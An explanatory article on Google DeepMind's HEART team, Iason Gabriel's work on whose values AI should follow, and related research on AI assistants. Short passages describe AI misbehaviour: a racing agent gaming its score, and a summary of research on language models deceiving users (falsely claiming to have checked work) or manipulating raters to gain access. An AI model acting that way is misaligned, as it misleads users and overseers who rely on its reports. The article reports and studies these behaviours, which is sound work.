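# Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART)

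## What is HEART, who works there and where does it sit in Google DeepMind?

The Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART) is part of Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Its members study which values AI systems should follow and how advanced AI affects people and societies. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher, leads the team. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it already owned, with its Google Brain research group.

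Much of the team's work concerns large language models, which are AI models trained on vast amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Further training teaches them to answer questions and follow instructions. Today's chatbots run on these models, and developers now also connect them to calendars, browsers and other tools so that they can carry out tasks.

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), Gabriel split the problem into the technical question of how to build values into a machine and the normative question of which values to build in, and whose. Engineers could solve the technical question completely and still produce a system that faithfully serves values nobody should want. HEART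 works mostly on the normative question, and its approach draws a good deal on what Gabriel did before he worked on AI.

### Gabriel before DeepMind

Gabriel earned his doctorate in political philosophy at Oxford, taught there, and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, according to *Iason Gabriel*, a profile by MINT, a philosophy lab where he is an affiliate. His early writing includes a critique of effective altruism, the movement that encourages people to do as much good as possible, typically by donating to the charities with the best evidence behind them. He criticized the movement briefly in *Response to effective altruism* (2015), for the magazine *Boston Review*, and at length in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*.

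The longer paper first distinguishes "thin" from "thick" effective altruism. The thin version is the view that people should use their spare resources to do the most good they can, guided by careful analysis, and it is compatible with almost any moral theory. The thick version also includes the claims that good means welfare, that the right act produces the largest sum of it, and that tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis and randomised trials can identify that act. Gabriel objects to the thick version.

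Some of them concern justice. Suppose a donor can split money equally between two villages that never interact, or give everything to one village and produce slightly more welfare overall. On the thick version, the donor should give everything to one village. Anyone who thinks birthplace shouldn't decide a person's prospects has a reason to split the money. In another case, the donor chooses between a programme for literate men in cities and a programme for illiterate widows and disabled people in the countryside. The men's programme yields more welfare, because the poorest are the most expensive to help. A donor who always chooses the larger total will repeatedly pass over the worst-off.

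In the hardest case, campaigners ask for money to push through sweatshop safety laws that would prevent deaths but also cut jobs. Gabriel expected most effective altruists to refuse, since William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had argued that poor people are better off with sweatshops than without them. But if workers have a right to protection from dangerous conditions, wages for many people can't simply outweigh the deaths of a few.

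Gabriel also criticised the movement's methods. Randomised trials suit projects that an organisation can repeat across hundreds of villages, but not national campaigns. At the time, all but one of the charities ranked highest by the movement's main evaluators treated neglected tropical diseases, which had plenty of trial evidence. Evaluators had also relied heavily on the disability-adjusted life year, which combines early death and illness in one number. By that measure, condoms do more against HIV/AIDS per dollar than antiretroviral drugs, which implies spending the whole budget on condoms. But most governments and affected populations have refused to leave the sick untreated. Gabriel argued that this is because people value living in a society where they can hope for treatment, a hope that the measure doesn't count.

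Finally, he questioned whether effective altruism works by its own standards. He argued that the recommended charities can use only so much money, and that large foundations are ready to cover any shortfall. If a small donor stopped paying for malaria prevention, a foundation would probably step in, so the donor's gift mostly frees up the foundation's money for something else. He also doubted that a movement that changes causes whenever the evidence changes could win political reforms. Abolitionists and civil rights campaigners stuck to one goal through long periods when success looked unlikely.

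Gabriel still thought the movement deserved support, and he proposed fairly modest remedies. Effective altruists could use equality and priority for the worst-off to break ties, check their recommendations for rights violations, and give different advice to donors with different values. Tie-breaking would make very little difference, and he concedes in a footnote that it would not change the verdict on the two villages or the rural widows. His remedies therefore depend mostly on tailoring advice to donors' values.

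Effective altruists replied to Gabriel. The philosopher Peter Singer wrote in *Reply* that the movement had no party line on whether justice matters in itself. In *Effective altruism*, Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) objected that Gabriel had roughly equated the movement with utilitarianism (the view that the right act produces the greatest total well-being) applied to global health. They said the movement was much broader in its ethics, causes and methods, but granted that some of his criticisms needed significant further study. In *Iason Gabriel writes what's wrong with effective altruism*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, one commenter complained that he was criticising decisions he imagined the charity evaluator GiveWell making rather than ones it had made.

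The point about breadth is only partly fair, because Gabriel limited himself to the thick version and said that not everyone in the movement held all of it. The complaint about imagined decisions seems stronger, because a thought experiment can show what a principle implies but not that anybody acted on it.

In his work on AI, as in this dispute, he distrusts any procedure that maximises a single number in the hope that everything else of value will follow, and he would rather accommodate people's disagreements about value than settle them. In support of tailored advice, he cited the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that free people will always arrive at reasonable but incompatible views of how to live.

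### From an ethics group to HEART

Gabriel joined DeepMind in August 2017, according to me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*, a machine-compiled profile and so a weak source for the month. The company's earlier ethics group was called DeepMind Ethics & Society. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* described it as a team of ethicists and policy researchers who worked with the AI researchers to understand how technical advances would affect society and to find ways to reduce risk. By September 2020, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, was introducing Gabriel as a member of DeepMind's "Ethics Research Team".

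The earliest datable public use of the name HEART seems to be in a Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*, with a deadline of 8 November 2024. In March 2025, Google Workspace's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* still used the older label, placing Gabriel in "DeepMind's ethics team". No public source settles whether HEART was a new team, a new name for the Ethics Research Team, or one part of a larger group that split up.

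Gabriel's 2020 paper "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" and the large 2024 report "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" both came out before any known public use of the name HEART. They are the foundation of HEART's work, but it would be a stretch to call them HEART publications.

### What the team is for, and what other teams do

In the advertisement, Google DeepMind described HEART's job as anticipating the broader effects of advanced AI, aligning the technology with human values, and guiding its design and deployment. The team was then leading work on AI agents, advanced assistants and value alignment, together with the company's foundational research, safety and policy teams. (An AI agent is a system that acts towards goals with some independence from human direction.) Its staff came from philosophy, political science, computer science and science and technology studies,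 among other fields. HEART was part of "responsibility research (R2)", a unit for interdisciplinary research on safe and beneficial AI.

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team does most of the company's technical alignment work, although HEART also has "alignment" in its name. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. The recruitment post *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* describes the team as the company's primary one for technical approaches to severe harms from AI. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) gave the team's aim as reducing existential and catastrophic risk. The team's researchers look for the sources of misaligned behaviour in Gemini models, study the models' inner workings, and build controls meant to work even if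 an AI agent inside the company is misaligned. They also advise executives on the risks.

The Responsible Development and Innovation team works closer to the products than HEART does. In an undated advertisement, *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher*, Google DeepMind asked for someone to do original ethics research and turn it into training datasets, evaluation protocols and policies for how models should behave. Both teams hire people with doctorates to study the ethics of new AI abilities, including agents. The main difference is that a policy researcher has to deliver rules and tests that model developers can adopt, while HEART's advertisement puts research publications first.

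Take an AI assistant that negotiates a rent increase on behalf of a tenant. A researcher on the AGI safety team might ask whether the model would deceive the people supervising it. HEART's kind of question is how hard the assistant should push for the tenant when the landlord also has interests that deserve respect. Someone in Responsible Development and Innovation would have to write the answer down as a policy and work out how to test a model against it. (The example is only an illustration. The teams' actual division of labour is surely messier.)

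Google DeepMind has also described two councils that review what other people in the company propose to do. The Responsibility and Safety Council assesses projects against Google's AI Principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very powerful systems. It isn't public whether anyone from HEART sits on either council.

Public evidence suggests that HEART can influence products but has no authority over them. In the 2024 advertisement, Google DeepMind expected the new researcher to contribute to the company's planning, development and evaluation practices, and to build relationships across the organisation so that the research could support other teams. The listed duties don't include approving, delaying or stopping a launch, so someone in that position changes a product by persuading the people who build it. How well this works can vary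 widely, and no public account seems to trace a particular product decision back to the team.

### Members and collaborators

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to publish a list of HEART's members, so the evidence for who belongs to it comes from what individual researchers and their hosts have written. That evidence is clearest for Gabriel. MINT says his interests include value alignment, the ethics of assistants, human rights and distributive justice (who should get what in a fair society).

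On his undated profile page at MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, Matija Franklin describes himself as a research scientist in HEART. He says he works on anticipating the societal effects of advanced AI, aligning AI with human values, and guiding the design and deployment of agents.

Arianna Manzini led the assistants report with Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, and also co-wrote with them an article in *Nature* that calls for a new ethics for AI agents. Assistants and agents are HEART's central subjects, so it's reasonable to treat her as part of the team. But this is an inference from her work, which is weaker evidence than Franklin's own statement.

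Keeling is a collaborator. His website gives his position as staff research scientist at Google, and the assistants report lists him under Google Research, a separate part of the company. He is also a philosopher with a doctorate from Bristol, and has worked on machine sentience with Jonathan Birch's group at the London School of Economics. He and Winnie Street wrote their book on AI welfare as fellows of the University of London's Institute of Philosophy, so it isn't HEART's or Google's work.

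The same caution applies to the many other people who contributed to the assistants report, because working on it doesn't show which team a person belongs to. Gabriel told Google Workspace that he, Manzini and Keeling gathered economists, sociologists, computer scientists and others, and asked each to apply their own expertise to a world full of AI assistants.

### Doing ethics inside a company

In interviews, Gabriel has made an argument that supports having philosophers work close to the engineering, although he doesn't present it as a defence of his own job. He told the Future of Life Institute that most technologies are not value-neutral, and that early design choices make some moral views easier to build in than others. His example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. This fits utilitarian thinking quite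 naturally, because a designer can treat reward as a stand-in for happiness. Rights are harder to fit in, since a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total reward. A theory like Kant's, which would have the system examine its reasons for acting and ask whether everyone could act on them, is harder still.

The host, Lucas Perry, countered that a machine trying to maximise happiness might discover that respecting rights and cultivating virtue were good ways to do it. Gabriel doubted this. He thought that human dignity, animal welfare and the well-being of future generations would get too little protection if they counted only as means to human happiness. He had disagreed with effective altruists on the same grounds, though about donors rather than machines.

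The reinforcement learning example is now dated. Language models learn from text that contains every major moral tradition, and developers can now give them written principles in ordinary language, which makes it much easier to state a right or a firm rule. Gabriel himself called his thoughts tentative and pointed out that nobody had really tried to build a full utilitarian or Kantian agent. Another of his examples is more relevant today. If developers want a system to learn fairness and humility from examples of good conduct, somebody still has to choose the examples. They can't choose solely from a survey of what people believe, because even very widely held beliefs can be wrong, as some past moral beliefs were. If Gabriel is right about this, somebody will be making moral choices during development whether or not the company employs a philosopher, and it helps to have people there who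 can recognise those choices.

He wanted to persuade philosophers of this as much as engineers, and said one purpose of his 2020 paper was to show moral and political philosophers that AI was worth their time. He discussed the same subject for a general audience in *Iason Gabriel* (2022), a Thoughts in Between podcast conversation about how AI differs from other technologies and what political philosophy can contribute to building ethical systems.

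In 2025 he told Google Workspace that the assistants report took almost two years and began from the question of what would come after language models. The group tried to picture a society with a million or a billion agents in it and then to "reason backwards to make good decisions in the present moment". Researchers who work this way inside a laboratory can study a product before the public has it, but they risk spending their effort on a future that never arrives. In this case, companies did build agents on top of language models, as the group had expected.

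The same interview also shows the awkward side of the arrangement. Google published it in a newsletter for users of its office software, under an introduction that lists Google's new agent products. The interviewer, the mathematician Hannah Fry, suggested that people would want to buy whichever assistant gave them an advantage over others. Gabriel replied that assistants don't have to meet in a chaotic market, and that a coordinated system might serve everyone better. He may well be right, but he didn't say who would make competing companies coordinate or what Google would give up for it. It is difficult for an employee to press those questions in public.

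### How things stand in late 2026

It isn't clear whether HEART still goes by that name. The last firmly dated use is in the 2024 advertisement. Franklin's profile and the me.sh page, which lists Gabriel as leading the "Humanity, Ethics and Alignment team", are undated. Gabriel now also has the title "AGI & Society Lead". This suggests a wider role than leading one research team, covering the social effects of general AI as a whole, but there seems to be no public explanation of the title. He could hold it while running HEART, or the company could have reorganised the team under a new name.

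Google DeepMind hired two more philosophers in 2026. Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already written with Gabriel about language models and AI agents, so HEART would be a natural team for her, but no public source places her there. Henry Shevlin came from Cambridge, where he worked on machine consciousness. *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* (Faisal, 2026) dates his arrival to around May 2026 and calls him the company's "first in-house philosopher". That can't be right in the ordinary sense, since Gabriel had been there for almost nine years by then. IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* describes Shevlin's job as working specifically on consciousness, and he may be the first person the company hired to do that. Neither article names his team.

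In its article on the appointment, IBTimes UK also quoted Tom McClelland, a Cambridge philosopher, on a more general concern. He had warned that the AI industry might exploit the inability to prove consciousness to make outlandish claims about its technology. The worry is fair, but it concerns how companies might use such research and isn't evidence about anything Shevlin has done.

The DeepMind Institute is a publishing platform, though its name makes it easy to confuse with a research team. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started it to discuss a world with AGI, and it was publishing essays by September 2026. The institute tells readers not to take these essays as Google's official view. Its early authors included Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan. Gabriel wrote none of the five essays on its front page in mid-September.

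Some of the institute's subject matter is still close to HEART's. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of interacting agents rather than as a single mind, which is close to the world of a billion agents that Gabriel's group had tried to picture. But Bratton and Agüera y Arcas work elsewhere in Google, and there is no public sign of an organisational link between the institute and HEART.

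## Whose values should AI follow, and how could that be decided fairly?

HEART's work on this question starts from Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines.

### Can engineers leave the values for later?

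Gabriel starts with the "simple thesis" that engineers can work out how to make AI follow values in general and then load whichever values people want, which would let them leave the philosophical questions until later. He doubts this, mainly because reinforcement learning fits closely with utilitarianism, as he told the Future of Life Institute. Some moral views fit less well because they require only that people get enough of something. For example, an assistant should show its user enough respect, but not so much that it never disagrees. For rights, the most promising method in 2020 was to train a system under fixed constraints, but engineers had to specify every constraint in advance, and the system respected them only approximately.

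Written principles have made the simple thesis more plausible since then, but training methods still limit which values a model can learn. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that OpenAI asked its annotators to consider helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and then reduced their judgements to a single score, which is lowered by both deep moral objections and mild dislike of the tone.

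### Six things an AI system could follow

Even with only one user to please, a designer has at least six options, and Gabriel finds a fault in each.

The system could follow **instructions**, but following them literally can produce results that the person giving them didn't want. In the myth, King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. An actual AI agent, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

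An AI could follow its user's **intentions**, doing what they meant by a request. Today's language models are much better at this than the systems of 2020. But people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a fast system will encounter situations where its user hasn't formed any intention.

AI could follow **revealed preferences**, the ones a person's behaviour shows. But many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, and everyday choices reveal little about what someone would want in an emergency. People also choose things that harm them, and have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality. People who have had few opportunities often learn to want little, so an assistant that studied their choices would conclude that they should get little.

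**Informed preferences** are what the user would want if rational and well informed. Following them avoids the user's mistakes but doesn't prevent malice, because a rational, well-informed person can still have terrible goals. Some philosophers reply that real rationality also rules out bad or worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which goals it rules out.

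**Interests** are what is actually good for the user, such as health, education and friendship. People agree more about these than about rationality. But stealing can be in someone's interest, and punishing an innocent person might serve a society's interests if it prevents a riot. A designer would also need to decide whether the interests of future people and animals count.

Gabriel therefore prefers **values**, meaning that the system does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Principles can combine the other options, for instance by letting users direct the system as they like unless they harm someone else. He doesn't think designers need to know whether objective moral facts exist, since in practice a machine can only follow people's beliefs about value. But designers do have to decide whose beliefs it follows, a question left open by the other five options.

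### Why fairness comes before truth

Reasonable people hold different and conflicting beliefs about value, a fact John Rawls called "reasonable pluralism". Gabriel argues that even if a philosopher discovered the correct moral theory, evidence and argument wouldn't convince everyone, so building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He also thinks it very unlikely that any existing theory is completely right.

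This argument isn't neutral between moral views, because it rests on the premise that people are free and equal. Someone who thinks the faithful should rule over unbelievers has no reason to accept it. Gabriel more or less acknowledges this when he says developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where most of a society supports those practices. His proposal is therefore better understood as fairness among people who are willing to cooperate, though this leaves open who counts as willing.

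In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he and Vafa Ghazavi applied the same concern to algorithms already in use and connected research on biased algorithms with research on the safety of more powerful AI.

### Three ways to choose principles

One way is to look for an **overlapping consensus**, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate. One person may support a right to bodily safety because life is sacred, another because the state owes it to its citizens, and a third because it reduces suffering.

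But the most widely accepted human rights are protections against things like violence, and these give an assistant little guidance on an ordinary request. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance, but they have less support. Human rights also apply mainly between states and individuals, so somebody has to work out what they require of a chatbot. Gabriel also considered a study of 84 ethical codes for AI. The codes converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but their writers meant very different things by these words. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa and South America had little representation. Gabriel concluded that talk of a consensus might be premature.

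Another way is Rawls's **veil of ignorance**, under which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and open to human control. More tentatively, he suggests they might require it to benefit the world's worst-off people. But they would need to know what kind of AI they were choosing for, because a personal assistant and a welfare system need different rules. An old objection to Rawls is that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind people as a real one does.

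The last is **social choice**, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Simple majorities can go in circles. Suppose three people rank three policies for a chatbot:

- Ana: strict, moderate, permissive
- Ben: moderate, permissive, strict
- Cleo: permissive, strict, moderate

Two of the three prefer strict to moderate, two prefer moderate to permissive, and two prefer permissive to strict. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved much more generally that, with three or more options, no method of turning everyone's rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to a third, and avoid making one person a dictator.

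Gabriel sees more promise in having people debate principles and vote on them than in a machine that continuously adds up preferences. A vote also shows that people have actually endorsed a principle, which the veil of ignorance can't show. But somebody must first decide who votes and by what rule, and people will disagree about that too.

### Testing the veil of ignorance

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, used a game to test the second idea. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom across five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

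Each participant joined a group of four, in which every member harvested trees from their own field. The other three members were bots, although most participants thought they were people. Members were randomly assigned dense or sparse fields, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many extra trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants behind the veil made this choice without knowing whether their own field was dense or sparse, while the others knew.

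| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 239 | Basic game, described in words and charts | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a virtual field | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

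An odds ratio of 2.6 would, for example, raise a group's share from 50% to about 72%. Weidinger and colleagues don't give the raw shares for this choice in the main text, but they write that most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), on the company's website, includes a chart whose description puts that group at almost 75%. The description is inconsistent about the other group, which it puts at almost 25% but also at about half the height of the first.

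Gabriel and McKee also overstated the result when they wrote that the pattern appeared in all five versions. The effect was no longer significant in study 5, where participants saw charts of the outcomes but no description of the principles. The researchers suggest that people need words to reason about morality. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may also be persuasive in itself, or the study may have been too small to detect the effect.

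After the game, the researchers asked participants which principle they would choose in another round, from a new field. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have earned more under the other principle. In study 2, 66% of these people kept their principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Most people who had chosen the largest total gave up that principle once it stopped benefiting them, whether or not they had chosen behind the veil. This is some evidence that the veil produces choices people will stand by, though the extra round was hypothetical and participants lost no money by keeping their principle.

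Participants also explained their choices. In study 1, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in their choices, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and less for political views. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness, and that they are not only insuring themselves against a bad field. That may be true, but participants gave their reasons after choosing, and anyone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged is likely to call it fair. If fairness explains the effect, it is also a little odd that it persisted in study 4, which involved no other people to be fair to.

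The game shows that hiding people's positions can change what they choose in the direction Rawls predicted, but it can't show that helping the worst-off is just. Nobody in the game had earned their field, and Schokkaert and Tarroux's survey of earlier research, *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (2021), found that people care a lot about where differences in income come from. They concluded that a majority won't necessarily support policies that give priority to the worst-off. The choice of options also matters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people liked a rule that guaranteed everyone a minimum and made the total above it as large as possible, but Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer one. Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus, in *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, that the study was a proof of concept and that choosing real principles requires democratically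 legitimate means.

### Four parties and their claims

The harvesting game left out the assistant's developer, which has its own interests. The value alignment chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment as a four-way, or "tetradic", relationship between the AI system, its user, its developer and society. On this view, a system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense in any of six ways, or if it harms the user or society while benefiting nobody.

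| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | User | The system manipulates the user to serve its own goals |
| AI system | Society | The system manipulates the user in a way that spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The user dominates other people with the system's help |
| Developer | User | The system manipulates the user to serve the developer's goals |
| Developer | Society | The developer profits while exposing the public to undue risk |
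| Society | User | Limits for the sake of national security restrict the user too much |
| Nobody | User | The system breaks and harms its user |
| Nobody | Society | The system is unfair and no one benefits |

Two combinations are deliberately left out. Strong privacy protections might favour users at the developer's expense, but Gabriel and colleagues regard that as a commercial rather than a moral problem. They also assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing, so a user can't wrong one by ignoring its goals.

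The table helps identify who might lose, but someone still has to decide how much loss counts as losing "disproportionately". Gabriel and colleagues would decide this using principles that come from a fair public process, which leads back to the question from 2020.

They use the model to criticise a popular standard, proposed by researchers at Anthropic, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They accept that it has worked well for chatbots, but say it doesn't settle what to do when a user's wishes conflict with the user's health, or when helping one person harms another. An honest answer to one person may expose another's secrets, and if privacy is a right, the assistant shouldn't simply weigh it against the benefits of disclosure.

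Gabriel and Keeling develop this criticism in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) and extend it to the view that AI should follow human intentions. They argue that both standards are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties. They also think both rest on the wrong kind of justification. A developer can justify an assistant to customers by saying that it is helpful, but this doesn't justify it to non-customers whom it has made worse off. Those people have claims, meaning things they can fairly demand of an AI system or its developer. Gabriel and Keeling therefore argue that AI should be aligned with the principles that a fair process produces.

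A defender of the older standards could reply that "harmless" already covers other people, but this works only if someone explains which harms count. They could also reply that a developer who can't make a system follow intentions can't make it follow fair principles either. That seems right, but it makes following intentions a technical step and not the final goal.

### An illustration: the last appointment

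In an invented case, a woman with a rash asks her AI assistant for the earliest possible appointment with a skin specialist. The clinic has one left this month. Her assistant checks the booking page every second and books the appointment ahead of a man with a suspicious mole, who can only phone during his lunch break.

The assistant did what she intended. It was helpful, and honest as long as it didn't exaggerate her symptoms. Whether it was harmless depends on whether losing a place in a queue counts as harm, and the assistant had no information about the man. In the four-party model, it may have favoured the user at society's expense. But an assistant is supposed to be somewhat partial to its user, and she would have done nothing wrong by phoning early herself.

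People behind a veil of ignorance wouldn't know how ill they were or whether they owned an assistant. They would probably let assistants search and book, but forbid them to invent symptoms or hold several appointments at once. They would also want the man's mole to count for more than the rash. AI Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Its title recommends some randomness in automated decisions. A clinic could follow that advice by putting urgent cases first and drawing lots between similar ones. The woman's assistant can't, because it has information about only one patient. So principles for assistants aren't enough, and the clinic's booking system needs a rule of its own.

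### Different settings, different people

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argued in "In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence" (2023) that the norms of good conversation depend on its purpose. A model that discusses science should keep to the evidence, while one that helps with a story can write false sentences without misleading anyone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin (then at University College London) and colleagues took up the idea in "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024). They proposed that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. This is difficult for a general chatbot because its role can easily change between messages, as when a novelist asks for a poisoning scene and then asks whether the dose would work.

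In "Power to the People?" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues, including Gabriel, examined projects that involve affected communities in building AI. They thought participation could reveal needs that developers would otherwise miss and give communities more control over technology. But they warned that companies can co-opt it by collecting people's knowledge and goodwill while keeping the decisions to themselves. Who benefits from participation therefore matters, as well as how many people take part.

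Recent research suggests that consulting more people will expose disagreement as often as it resolves it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed short statements from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But some people who asked for truth wanted sources, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. Respondents also disagreed about how human-like a model should be and how strict its safety limits should be. All of them were English-speaking online workers, and the two people who classified the answers agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but the finding that people meant different things by truth doesn't depend much on them.

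Developers could leave some of these disagreements to personal settings. That would work for sources or a friendly tone, but not for the clinic, where the woman's settings can't determine what she owes the man. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, recommend fitting alignment to its context and involving more people in it, but concede that this can't replace wider social change. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, return to impartial deliberation and discuss a theory that people, and perhaps machines, use mental shortcuts to estimate what everyone affected would agree to. They suggest that a modified version of the theory could help find principles for AI.

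### Vague principles and private decisions

One objection to this approach is that people can agree on principles only when these are too vague to guide action. Gabriel raised it himself in 2020, quoting the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt's complaint that words such as "fair" and "dignity" hide deep disagreements. Newer work makes the problem look worse. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train models, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Somebody then has to use judgement, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that annotators have far too much unexamined freedom to do so. It also warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of admirable principles creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

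The best reply is probably that law has the same problem and manages it. Courts apply vague principles to particular cases, give reasons and build up precedents that people can challenge. Gabriel already requires that a fair process produce concrete guidance, and the clinic case suggests that people can be quite specific once they know the setting. But if most of the content comes from interpretation, the interpreters need to be accountable too, and a single vote on general principles wouldn't make them accountable.

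The other objection is that the company still decides. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that developers often choose a model's principles privately, from a mixture of company policies, legal texts and human rights documents. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, human feedback and training on written principles, and conclude that none of these gives a model's answers enough legitimacy where reasonable people disagree.

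Gabriel's defenders can fairly say that a standard is useful even when nobody meets it, because it gives outsiders grounds for complaint, and that he and his colleagues expect governments to make the binding rules. But a company that organises a public consultation picks the questions and the participants, and can ignore the answers. A reasonable test of such a consultation is whether the company would have to accept a result that cost it money. Neither the veil experiments nor the four-party model would force it to, so the obligation would have to come from regulators or from a binding commitment by the company itself.

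## How can AI assistants help or harm the people who use them?

DeepMind researchers were studying this question before most people had used a chatbot. In 2021, Gabriel co-wrote two papers that raised many of the problems he and his colleagues returned to in their 2024 report on assistants.

### Two early papers on language models

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) argued that a system that only produces text could do serious harm, which seemed unlikely at a time when most alignment research concerned machines that act in the physical world. People deceive and manipulate each other mainly with words, and a system could learn to do the same by accident if its designers rewarded the wrong thing or trained it on flawed data.

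They adapted their definition of deception from research on animal signals, so it doesn't require intent. A system deceives a person if the person takes its output to mean something false and responds in a way that would make sense if it were true, and that response benefits the system. The benefit can be just a higher score on whatever its training rewards. For example, a chatbot trained on user ratings deceives a student if it tells her it has double-checked her sums when it hasn't, and she rates it highly. A false statement that gained the chatbot nothing would be an error. The distinction is useful because developers can change what they reward, even though they can't prevent every error.

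Manipulation was harder to define. Kenton and colleagues called a system's output manipulative if it gets a beneficial response by bypassing someone's reasoning, giving them a faulty belief or emotion, or putting them under pressure. They conceded that this might include jokes and stories with plot twists, but they preferred a definition that was too broad to one that was too narrow. They worried especially that a system would manipulate the people who rate it, or persuade someone to give it internet access. Companies have since made internet access an ordinary product feature.

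The other paper, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, is a classification of 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- exposure of private or sensitive information
- false or misleading information
- malicious uses, such as fraud and disinformation
- harms from conversation with a human-like system
- environmental damage, worse jobs and unequal access

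The researchers labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated" and looked for its origin, which often suggests a remedy. If a model leaks private data that was in its training set, developers can remove that data from the set. But remedies can also do harm, as when measures against toxic language make a model work less well for some social groups. The researchers finished in the summer of 2021. They deliberately left out benefits, as well as risks that depended on far more capable systems.

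Their classification has lasted fairly well. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks collected from earlier classifications, used a later version as its starting framework, partly because that version and its related papers were among the most cited works found for the database.

### Anticipating harm before the evidence exists

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which has 57 authors, covers assistants that converse in ordinary language and also plan and carry out actions for their users. Gabriel and colleagues wrote it when such systems barely existed, arguing that once everybody knows what a technology does to people, it is probably too late to change it. Their method, which they called "sociotechnical speculative ethics", was to work out what the technology could plausibly do and use evidence about similar systems to predict how people and institutions would respond.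 The 20 chapters start with the technology, then cover values, safety and misuse, then the individual user, and finally society, including jobs, misinformation and the environment.

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" acknowledges that it will have blind spots because it was written mainly by experts. It recommends experiments to test its conjectures and more participation by the people whom assistants will affect. The limited public participation is slightly awkward, since Gabriel had co-written a paper on public participation in AI, "Power to the People?", two years earlier.

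### Why satisfying preferences isn't enough

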